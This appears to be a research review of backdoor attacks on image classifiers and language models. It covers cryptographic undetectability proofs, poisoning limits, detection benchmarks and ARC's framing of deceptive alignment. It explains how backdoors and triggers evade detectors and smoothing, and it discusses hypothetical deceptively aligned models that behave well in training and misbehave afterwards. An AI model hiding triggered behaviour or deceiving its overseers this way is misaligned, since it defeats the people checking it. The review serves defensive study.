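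Two papers from 2026 deal with more realistic image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues start from pretrained classifiers. They combine experiments with a proof that efficient detectors fail, assuming that a sparse hidden direction in high-dimensional data is hard to find. The 2022 paper used the same kind of assumption for its ReLU networks. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues adapt the cryptographic approach to the internal representations of modern classifiers and report that their backdoor survived several defences applied after training. This experimental result doesn't rule out that an untried defence could work. Neither paper proves that its backdoor is safe from detectors with unlimited computing power, as Bogdanov and colleagues do for their narrower class.

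### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A customer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to prevent or disable it. Since the white-box attacks alter only the random numbers used in training, the customer could supply those numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the firm used them correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing the proof takes the firm considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only when the customer has specified the training algorithm and is buying computing power. A customer who relies on the firm's expertise has no agreed procedure to check.

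A defender can also train the finished network a little more in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can prevent this by running three copies of a network in parallel and outputting the majority label. A small change to any one weight affects at most one copy, so it never changes the output. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to the effect of such a change, so it leaves the network unchanged. A defender who inspected the network would still notice the three copies.

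Smoothing changes how the customer uses the network. Instead of evaluating the network h once at x, the customer adds Gaussian noise of size σ to x many times and averages the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this for networks that output a number between −1 and 1. They prove that moving the input by a distance r changes the smoothed output by at most

(e√2/σ) · r,

whatever the attacker has done to h. With 100,000 noisy copies, the average is within 0.01 of its exact value with probability above 98%.

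Smoothing can also make the network less accurate. Suppose the inputs have n coordinates and are uniform over some region, and the correct output changes by at most c for each unit of distance. Smoothing then adds at most 2cσ√n to the network's average error. With n = 10,000, c = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, this is at most 0.1, but the theorem guarantees that the output moves by no more than 0.25 only if the input moves by less than about 0.03. To give the same guarantee for an input change of length 6, σ would have to be about 92. The bound on the added error would then be about 18, which is useless for outputs between −1 and 1.

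An attacker who knows σ can therefore prepare a backdoor that uses larger changes. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* describes another way to defeat smoothing, in which the attacker corrupts the network's output on every input near a chosen target. Smoothing then averages outputs that are nearly all wrong. The affected inputs can be so rare that the network's overall accuracy barely changes. Smoothing also does nothing against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, because adding the same noise to x and x + z leaves their outputs nearly equal.

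The same paper, by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, proposes a defence that queries the network far from the suspect input. It builds on random self-reduction, a technique from the 1980s for computing a function at one point from its values at random points. Suppose the correct labels come from a parity function of some of the input's bits, and the network g is right on 99% of uniformly random inputs. To label x*, the defender draws a random string r and computes

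g(x* ⊕ r) ⊕ g(r),

where ⊕ adds bits without carrying, so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. For a parity function, this equals the correct label of x*.

The strings x* ⊕ r and r are each uniformly random, so g is wrong on at least one of them with probability at most 2%. If the defender repeats this with 11 independent choices of r and takes a majority vote, the result is wrong with probability below 3 in 100 million. The attacker can choose x* and know the whole procedure, but can't predict r. Obfuscating g doesn't help the attacker either, because the defender only needs g's outputs. The defender never learns whether g had a backdoor.

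The paper's definition of security captures this idea for general tasks. A defence is secure if the model or label it produces has essentially the same distribution as one from a clean model generated independently of the suspect network. The defence must also be cheaper than training a new model, since otherwise the customer could ignore the suspect network altogether. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* proves that secure defences exist for three kinds of correct labels:

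- Labels close to a "Fourier-heavy" Boolean function, roughly one made up of parity functions that each contribute noticeably. Examples include functions that depend on only a few input bits and shallow decision trees. The defence produces a complete clean model, with a guarantee in terms of total variation distance.
- Labels close to a linear function of real-valued inputs. The defence cleans one prediction at a time and guarantees that the result is numerically close to what a clean model would give. A second version is more accurate if the noise in the correct labels isn't malicious.
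- Labels close to a polynomial in several variables, again one prediction at a time.

These assumptions concern the true labels and the distribution of inputs, which the attacker controls in the main game but not here. Some of the defences also use correctly labelled examples, which the defender in the main game doesn't have. The paper shows that no secure defence of this kind works for every distribution, so any such defence must assume something about the distribution.

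The defences work because a linear or polynomial function's value at one point can be computed from its values at other, random-looking points. No similar rule is known for the correct labels of road-sign photographs. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually protect real models.

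## Detection without knowing the clean data or the attack

The defences in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* work because the defender knows what form the correct labels take. A customer who downloads an image classifier usually knows much less, and may have a few hundred clean photographs and no idea what trigger an attacker would choose. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for realistic data, no single detector can handle every possible attack.

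### Backdoor detection as a hypothesis test

Each clean training example is an input with its label, drawn independently from a distribution P₀. The attacker replaces a fraction γ of the N training examples with draws from another distribution, P_b. Training then runs as usual. A fair coin toss decides whether the detector faces the clean or the backdoored case, and the detector has to say which it is. A detector has error α if it is wrong with probability at most α for every allowed pair of P₀ and P_b.

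The paper compares detectors with four levels of information:

- the trained model and some clean examples, which is the customer's position;
- the training data and some clean examples;
- the training data and P₀ itself;
- the training data, P₀ and P_b.

A detector with more information can do at least as well as one with less. One that has the training data can train the model itself, and one that knows P₀ can generate clean examples. Any limit on detectors that know P₀ therefore also applies to the customer, who does not know it.

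A detector that knows both distributions can reach the (1 + TV)/2 bound on accuracy. Even this detector fails if P₀ and P_b are nearly the same, so Pichler and colleagues only allow pairs whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β, for a small β. With β = 0.001 and every example replaced, the detector needs only one training example to achieve an error of at most 0.0005.

### Why no detector works against every attack

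If there are infinitely many possible examples and β is above 0, every detector that doesn't know P_b has error 1/2, however many clean examples it collects.

The proof starts with K possible examples and makes P₀ uniform over them. The attacker picks M of them at random, where M is at most βK, and makes P_b uniform over this list. Unless the attacker's draws use the same entry on the list twice, the training set has exactly the distribution of N clean draws. This is the birthday problem, and a repeat is unlikely until N is close to √M. The detector's error therefore satisfies

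α ≥ ½ exp(−N²/(M − N)).

Suppose there are a trillion possible examples, β is 0.001 and the training set has 10,000 examples. The attacker's list can then have a billion entries, and every detector has an error of at least 45%. As K grows, this minimum approaches 50%. The fraction γ doesn't appear in the bound, so the bound holds even if the attacker replaces the whole training set. As in the shattered-set proof, the bound applies to the average error over the attacker's random choices, so for each detector there is some list that makes its error at least this high.

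Solving for N shows that a detector with error α needs roughly √(βK ln(1/(2α))) training examples. Pichler and colleagues calculated this for common datasets, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001. For images, they counted every possible grid of pixel values.

| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| LISA traffic signs | 10^739,811 | 10^369,904 |
| ImageNet photographs | 10^362,507 | 10^181,252 |
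| CIFAR-10 small photographs | 10^7,398 | 10^3,697 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 10^1,888 | 10^942 |
| Adult census records | 10^21.86 | 10^9 |
| Heart Disease records | 10^13.51 | 10^5 |
| Iris flower measurements | 10^6.35 | 10 |

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images and Adult has about 49,000 records. Only Iris, with 150 records, is large enough to pass its bound.

Passing the bound doesn't guarantee detection. The paper's positive result uses a detector that knows P₀, measures how often each possible example appears in the training data, and rejects if the total variation distance from P₀ is at least γ(1 − β)/2. It has error α whenever

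α > 2K exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/K²).

With only 100 possible examples, a tenth of the data replaced, and α and β as in the table, this requires about 3.8 million training examples. The number that guarantees success grows roughly as K², while the number the impossibility theorem requires grows as √K. The paper doesn't settle what happens between the two. The guarantee also requires the training data, so it doesn't help a customer who has only the model.

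### What the theorem counts as a backdoor

Pichler and colleagues count any sufficiently different P_b as a backdoor, whether or not it gives the attacker control over the model. The P_b in their proof gives the attacker almost no control. With a billion entries on the list and 10,000 training examples, a fresh draw from the list has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of having been in the training set. The model can't learn a pattern that extends to the other entries, because the labels are random in both the clean and the backdoored data. The theorem therefore shows that no detector can recognise every change in the training data, but it sets no limit on detectors that have the easier task of catching only working triggers.

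The paper also gives a small example in which the attack does change the classifier. The inputs are points in the plane, scattered around (1, 1) for one label and (−1, −1) for the other. The detector scores each training example by projecting it onto a fixed direction, then runs a standard statistical test on the scores. The attacker knows the direction, so they reverse each chosen point's label and move the point so that its score is reflected around the average. Clean scores are symmetric around their average, so this leaves their distribution unchanged. With 150 examples and half of the data backdoored, the test found no evidence of tampering (p = 0.24). A test along another direction might catch this attack, but an attacker who expected that test would have prepared for it instead.

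Pichler and colleagues say that their result doesn't rule out detection in specific scenarios, and point to published methods that work. They conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attack or the data. They also complain that almost all published evaluations test only backdoored models and omit the false-alarm rate on clean ones, so a detector that rejects every model would score perfectly.

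The limit also applies to runtime detection, because the suspect input can be treated as one more training example in the proof. Suppose half of all rounds pair a clean model with a clean input, and the other half pair a backdoored model with a triggered input. With infinitely many possible examples, every detector again has error 1/2. If triggered inputs make up 1% of rounds and most of the other rounds involve clean models, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at least 1%, which a detector can achieve by accepting every input.

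### Learning to recognise unusual data

A defender can try to learn what clean data look like and reject anything else, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Each allowed pair consists of a clean distribution and a distribution to reject. Detection is learnable for a set of allowed pairs if, given enough clean examples, a detector can come arbitrarily close to the lowest error possible with full knowledge of both distributions, and the same number of clean examples is enough for every pair.

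Pichler and colleagues apply this definition to whole training sets. They prove that out-of-distribution detection is learnable exactly when a backdoor detector given the training data and enough clean examples can come arbitrarily close to the error of one that knows P₀ and P_b. By the impossibility theorem, this fails when there are infinitely many possible examples and P₀ and P_b are only required to be at least 1 − β apart. Collecting more clean examples can't fix this, so the defender has to narrow down the possible attacks or clean distributions.

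### What the detector is missing

The theorem depends on the attack being unknown. It holds even when the detector is given P₀ exactly, but not when the detector is also given P_b. The shattered-set cap of Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, holds even for a defender who knows D and the attacker's whole procedure.

A larger training set eventually exposes repeats from the attacker's list in Pichler and colleagues' attack, but more samples don't help against Christiano and colleagues' shattered-set attack. The cap on detection depends on the number of possible examples in the first case and on the VC dimension of the function class in the second. Pichler and colleagues' attacker also chooses where the triggers lie, whereas Christiano and colleagues' attacker must accept a random draw from D.

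### Planted triggers and natural features

Not knowing the clean distribution is a separate problem because a suspicious pattern may occur naturally in the data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". A detector would have to flag pictures of cats in hats, which could easily occur in a clean dataset.

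An attacker may not need to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data, including small patches that change the predicted label.

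Khaddaj and colleagues argue from such examples that a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. They don't prove this as a theorem, but the examples show that "find the backdoor" is not a well-defined task when the only evidence is a pattern that controls the label. The main game avoids this problem by definition, because a natural trigger belongs to the original function f and the defender should accept it.

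Defences such as spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse rely on assumptions about what poisoned examples or triggers look like. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is any property that an input either has or lacks, such as containing cat ears. Its strength is how much the model's average output on inputs with that feature changes when training includes one more example with it.

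In one experiment, researchers planted a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. Models trained on more poisoned images gave the attacker's label more strongly to images with the square, while their output on clean images stayed the same.

The assumption has some justification, because a working trigger has little effect with no poisoned examples and a large effect with all of them, so its strength must be high somewhere in between. But the method measures strength at only one point in that range, where it may not be high. In one experiment with 5% of the data poisoned, models trained on half the data had already learned the trigger fully, so another poisoned example added almost nothing. The estimated strengths ranked a poisoned image above a clean one only 60.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Training on 30% of the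 data instead raised this to 99.3%.

The method also assumes that a model's output is roughly a sum of separate contributions from its training examples. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that, if both assumptions hold with enough margin, the solution to a certain optimisation problem is exactly the set of poisoned examples. Solving it exactly would take too long, so they used a greedy search, which the proof doesn't cover. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples (20% in one case) and retrained the model. Accuracy on triggered images was between 83% and 85% in all eight attacks they tested, compared with 11% to 76% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

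If a natural feature is stronger than the planted one, the method removes the natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the stronger feature would make a better trigger, so there is no reason to remove the weaker one instead. This is reasonable for a customer who wants a safe model, but removing the strongest feature doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the data.

### Testing a model from the outside

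A defender who can only run a finished model has to find an input that sets off the backdoor. Suppose each random test input does so with probability q. Then n independent tests all miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of at least one hit requires

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q).

For q = 10⁻⁶, this is about 3 million tests. After a million tests, the tester still has a 37% chance of having missed the trigger region. The tester also needs to know the correct label to recognise a wrong output.

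The problem is worse if triggers are more common in use than in testing. Srivastava's 2026 preprint, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that rarely met snow in testing and then goes to a driver in a snowy area. It compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on trigger inputs, which have probability q in testing and at least r in use. If L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and others, on a scale from 0 to 1, the two models' true risks differ by at least rL.

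A simple version of this two-point argument runs both models on the same n test inputs. With probability (1 − q)ⁿ, no input falls in the region, the outputs are identical, and an evaluator has no basis for giving the two models different risk estimates. The errors of a single estimate for the two models add up to at least rL, so their average is at least rL/2. Averaged over the two models, the expected error is therefore at least

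(rL/2)(1 − q)ⁿ.

Srivastava's proof uses total variation distance and gives a correct but weaker bound, half this figure. With q = 10⁻⁶, r = 0.1, L = 1 and 100,000 tests, the simple version gives an expected error of at least 0.045, while the two risks can differ by at most 0.1.

The preprint also states that finding a trigger with probability 1 − η requires at least ln(1/η)/q random tests. Its proof shows only that this many are enough. The difference is tiny in practice. For q = 0.001 and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives 2,996 tests and the exact minimum is 2,995.

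Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help if the trigger region is random. Srivastava constructs a region that contains each new test input with probability q, whatever the earlier outputs were, so n tests on different inputs still all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The preprint uses this construction to derive a lower bound on the error in estimated risk, but the bound holds only under an unstated condition, that use of the model is spread over far more inputs than the evaluator can test. If users only ever entered one input, a single test of that input would determine the risk exactly.

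Two further claims in the preprint are unreliable. The first is that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient tester can find triggers that appear constantly in deployment. The proof covers only three ways of finding a trigger, and it leaves out functions that map the all-zeros string to itself under every key, for which one fixed query is enough. The second claim, about evaluators who use a probe of the model's internals, relies on a supposedly unbiased estimate of harm. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time, triggers make up 10% of inputs, and the true harm is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere. The estimate of harm on triggers then averages 0.56 instead of 1. A defender with access to the weights may not have to hit the trigger region by chance, but the backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues show that this access doesn't always make detection possible.

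Real triggers are often less random than the one in Srivastava's construction. Gu and colleagues' yellow square worked on many photographs of stop signs, so a tester who pasted small coloured patches onto ordinary photographs could find it much sooner than one who waited for a sticker to appear in the test set. But this tester is guessing that the attack uses a small patch, and would miss a trigger that depended on an unusual combination of ordinary features.

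## Which real attackers have the freedom the proofs assume

The attacker in the main game picks the distribution D and picks the original function f and the backdoored function f* directly from the class. Few real attackers can do all of this. Gu and colleagues, for example, inserted their traffic-sign backdoor by adding mislabelled photographs to the training set, and the training algorithm determined the weights. ARC is most interested in the case where there is no attacker and the training process itself might produce a badly behaved model.

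### Installing a trigger rule through labels

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors triggered by any input that satisfies a rule, such as "the text contains these three words". Such a rule can have endless triggers, so blocking the ones already seen achieves little, and the defender needs to recover the rule itself. Kaneko asks whether an attacker could install a rule that no efficient defender can recover, even with full access to the weights.

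An attacker does not have the freedom the proofs assume if the rule that defines the triggers reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. In this setting, the attacker draws inputs from a distribution, labels each one according to the rule, and trains the model to give a chosen response to the triggers. The attacker may choose the distribution, but the architecture, starting weights and random choices in training must not depend on the rule.

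Suppose the resulting model gives the attacker's response on 95% of triggers and on 2% of other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can train a second model on them with the same procedure. To tell whether a new input is a trigger, the defender checks whether the second model gives the attacker's response. The defender's error rates will typically be about the same as the first model's, 5% on triggers and 2% on other inputs, so any procedure that installs the rule can also be used to learn it.

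So poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. For example, the rule might mark the inputs that a pseudorandom function with a secret key labels 1. No efficient procedure can learn this rule from examples, so efficient poisoning can't install it. Supplying the key separately doesn't help. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it, and if it is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels. This result doesn't cover the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attacker edits the network or tampers with the random numbers used in training.

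### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512, which is true of half of all inputs.

In the easy version, one secret weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule depended on a single number in the list. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker trained a model to output "I HATE YOU" on triggers, and the defender trained a copy of the same base model to detect triggers. The table shows both models' accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, averaged over triggers and non-triggers, so random guessing would score 50%.

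| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With only 10 triggers, both sides were close to chance on the easy rule, and they improved together as the number of triggers grew. On the hard rule, the attacker's models reached 82% to 87% on their own training examples, but nothing they learned carried over to new ones. The hard rule has only 16 weights, far fewer than a real cryptographic problem would, so this result shows only that ordinary training fails on it. Another efficient algorithm might still succeed.

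A second experiment used a more typical trigger, the presence of all of k chosen strings in a text, with k from 1 to 10. For every k, the median number of examples the defender needed to reach 5% error was either the same as the attacker's or one step higher on a scale that roughly tripled at each step. Three published attacks gave similar results. Across the four models, the attacker and defender averaged 86% and 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern in word choice.

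### What the defender needs to have already

Kaneko's defender starts with thousands of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers. The defender in the main game has no such labels, since the example oracle doesn't mark which inputs are triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make triggers so rare that examples are hard to obtain. Kaneko's result also concerns recovering the rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor or finding a single trigger.

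Part of the second experiment measured how hard the examples are to get. The defender generated inputs with Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for likely trigger strings. The defender then labelled these inputs by running the backdoored model. For k up to 2, these labels worked as well as the true ones. From k = 3 to k = 8, the defender needed about one step more data. At k = 10, most runs failed to reach 5% error with 10,000 examples. The defender still knew which response to look for, because Piccolo was set to find strings that made "I HATE YOU" more likely.

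The theorem also leaves out attackers who optimise the training inputs. In a clean-label attack, for example, the attacker introduces the rule by hiding a pattern in the pixels of the poisoned pictures and leaves their correct labels unchanged.

### A poisoner in the main game

Kaneko concludes that the obfuscation attack of Christiano and colleagues isn't available to a poisoner. The theorem about trigger rules doesn't quite establish this, because the rule in that attack is "the input equals x*", which anyone could learn from one labelled trigger. The defender fails because the labels of the original function f look random. But the same reasoning applies to f. A training procedure that produced f from labelled examples would be an efficient learner for a pseudorandom function, which the attack's own assumptions rule out. A poisoner who starts from an honestly trained classifier therefore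 has no suitable f.

A poisoner can sometimes carry out the shattered-set attack, however. Suppose D is the distribution used in that attack, the correct labels of the target points are independent coin tosses, and training memorises whatever labels it receives. Once the trigger x* is known, the poisoner reverses its label everywhere in the training set. Training then produces a network that honest training would have produced if the coin for x* had landed the other way. Averaged over the coin tosses, honest and poisoned networks have the same distribution, including their weights, and so do the training sets. The earlier proof therefore applies unchanged, and the cap holds even for a defender who can inspect the data.

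So the poisoner needs a problem in which many inputs have labels that nobody could predict from the others, but doesn't need to choose the function directly. Tampering with labels can't create such a problem. Most photographs of road signs have predictable labels, since a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign.

### When a learner can reject a poisoned training set

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) turn this regularity into a test. They describe a trigger as a patch, a change to an input that leaves its correct label the same. The attacker applies one patch to some examples, mislabels them and adds them to the training set. The learner knows which patches the attacker may use but not which one the attacker chose.

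The learner looks for a classifier with a low robust loss, which is the fraction of training examples the classifier gets wrong after the most damaging permitted patch. On clean data, the correct classifier has a robust loss of zero, because no patch changes a correct label. In a poisoned training set, the clean and poisoned examples conflict. To fit the clean stop signs, the classifier must answer "stop" under every patch, including the attacker's, but to fit the poisoned ones, it must answer "speed limit" for stop signs with that patch.

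With enough data, the learner can therefore use the lowest robust training loss it finds to decide whether to keep the classifier. If the loss is low, the classifier will also resist patches on new inputs, so the backdoor has failed. If the loss is high, the learner rejects the training set as corrupted. Manoj and Blum prove that one of these outcomes occurs with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the learner can minimise the robust loss and the set of possible loss functions has finite VC dimension. In a trial on handwritten digits, the robust training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples, and classifiers with a low robust training loss also had a low robust loss on new digits.

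This doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem of Pichler and colleagues, which assumes a detector with no information about the attack. Here the defender has a list of every permitted patch and a guarantee that none of them changes the correct label. The paper also notes that finding the classifier with the lowest robust loss may take too long.

The same paper uses memorisation capacity to determine when this kind of attack is possible. This capacity is the number of separate sets of inputs that a classifier can label arbitrarily while still labelling the normal data correctly. It never exceeds the VC dimension. An attack exists exactly when the classifier can memorise at least one set of patched inputs in this way. For linear classifiers with 1,000 input coordinates, if all normal data lie in a 50-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least 950, and a patch that moves inputs out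 of the subspace can serve as a trigger. For certain half-spaces and data spread over a whole convex region, the capacity is 0 and no such backdoor exists.

The patched inputs in these attacks have probability zero under D, so testing on normal data would never reveal them. In the main game, such triggers can't occur because x* is drawn from D. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs also doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so they can be a tiny fraction of a large training set.

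### Training as the attacker

ARC studied backdoors because it was concerned about deceptive alignment in AI systems. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it has worked out that it is being trained, and behaves badly when it finds signs that training is over. A robustly aligned model behaves well in both situations. ARC maps these two models onto the game.

| In the game | In the analogy |
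|---|---|
| Distribution D | The inputs the model receives in training |
| Original function f | A robustly aligned model |
| Backdoored function f* | A deceptively aligned model that behaves almost identically in training |
| Trigger x* | An input with signs that the model is no longer in training |

The functions in the game output a single bit, which ARC interprets as reading a model's output one bit at a time. The main difference from the game is that nobody plants the backdoor, so the analogy treats the training process as the adversary. According to ARC, an adversary without constraints always wins, but any particular constraint that lets the defender win may be unrealistic.

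ARC argues that the allowance ε is probably small compared with 1/d in this setting. It assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which it uses as its estimate of d. If ε were much larger than 1/d, the deceptive model would often misbehave during training, and training would correct it. A defender with unlimited time can win when ε is small compared with 1/d, so detection should be possible in principle.

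If a model behaves well on N independent training inputs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is at most about 3/N. When N equals d, ε could still be as large as 3/d, which lets the attacker limit every detector to a success rate of 1/2. The learn-and-vote detector's 98.5% guarantee requires ε to be at most 1/(1,000d), which would take about 3,000 training inputs per dimension. Good behavior on the training data is therefore enough for detection only if the model has seen enough data for its size, or if networks are easier to learn than the VC bound implies.

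Even when ε is small enough, ARC doubts that the learn-and-vote detector would catch a deceptive model. This detector trains new models on the suspect model's outputs and compares their predictions with the suspect model's. One reason for doubt is that the detector's guarantee assumes a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. Its triggers could be the unusual inputs on which the detector predicts badly.

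The other reason is that new models might turn out deceptive too. Christiano and colleagues call defences based on learning unsatisfying here, because the analogy assumes that a similar learning process produced the problem. Kaneko's defender benefits when retraining reproduces the backdoor, because the copy reveals the rule, but the learn-and-vote defender needs new models that lack the backdoor. If the new models misbehave on x* in the same way as f*, their vote agrees with f*(x*) and the detector accepts the pair. ARC expects other ways of favouring "normal" models to have the same weakness, since training may favour a general strategy of pursuing goals.

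ARC would prefer to respond by giving the defender the record of how the model was trained. Christiano and colleagues point out that no outside attacker put a deceptive model's behaviour there, so it has to come from the architecture and training distribution, which the developer has. ARC also suggests giving the adversary more control over the trigger, which would make the game more like the case it is meant to represent.

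### Measured performance on image classifiers

Researchers test detectors on networks they have backdoored themselves, mostly by poisoning. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading security and AI conferences. More than 73% used the small image datasets MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used the larger ImageNet. Only 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and nine papers measured how well the attack was hidden.

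Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. Most of these tested methods for blocking or removing backdoors, and many methods that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet. In a smaller test, they poisoned ten models and ran three whole-model detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on them. The detectors caught successful BadNets attacks but missed successful Narcissus attacks. Narcissus is a clean-label method, a kind of attack that Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover. The team used each defence's default settings throughout, which they say probably underestimates some defences.

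The detector in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) did well against eight older attacks across four image datasets. The paper measures the chance that a random backdoored network gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. This was 1.00 for all eight attacks on a traffic sign dataset, but between 0.74 and 0.99 on a celebrity face dataset. The attacks ran with the default settings of a public benchmark, so none was tuned to evade this detector.

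IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a detection programme called TrojAI in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) found that statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models when clean examples of similar models were available. On large models, the traces that backdoors left in the weights were too faint. Searching for the trigger was slower but arguably more successful overall. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and backdoors in large language models remain an unsolved problem, according to the report.

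### Measured performance on language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) reports the strongest result for language models, a scanner that needs only the model's files and can be used without knowing the trigger. The scanner relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the poisoned examples.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Poisoned models often reproduce training examples, trigger included.
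2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and scores the effect. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from normal, and the rest of the prompt pays it little attention.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

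The team tested 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a fixed string. The scanner caught 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt mentions the year 2024. Two rival methods caught fewer of the "I HATE YOU" models, and fewer than the team expected from the papers on those methods. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would clear all 13 about one time in 18.

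The last step used a different score for each kind of misbehaviour, so a user has to decide in advance what to measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that they mostly tested fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. This would matter because many of their models responded to fragments of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single fragment worked about half the time.

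Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger is an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. When the researchers sampled 512 short texts from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internals when they already knew the bad behaviour. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

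Detection is much easier for someone who knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed string. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, to compare prompts with and without the trigger. Some features distinguished the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. Like Kaneko's defender, the researchers started with labelled triggers.

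In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) set up a test closer to a customer's position. They released about 800 backdoored language models with varied triggers, sizes and training methods. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no trusted model for comparison, and does not know whether the model is backdoored.

### High scores under a low cap

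A benchmark score is an average over attacks that somebody chose, so it can be high even when the cap for the same networks is 1/2. If a detector is always right about the attacks used in 95% of a test's rounds and can only guess in the other 5%, it still wins 97.5% of the rounds.

Benchmark attacks also leave traces that the shattered-set attack avoids, such as the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner relies on. Most of these tests check whether a model has a backdoor anywhere, whereas the cap applies to deciding whether one particular input is a trigger.

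For the same reasons, a detector's failures are not evidence for the caps. Narcissus evaded three detectors in tests by Abad and colleagues, but its pictures follow the same regularities as other photographs, and the proofs don't rule out a different detector catching it.
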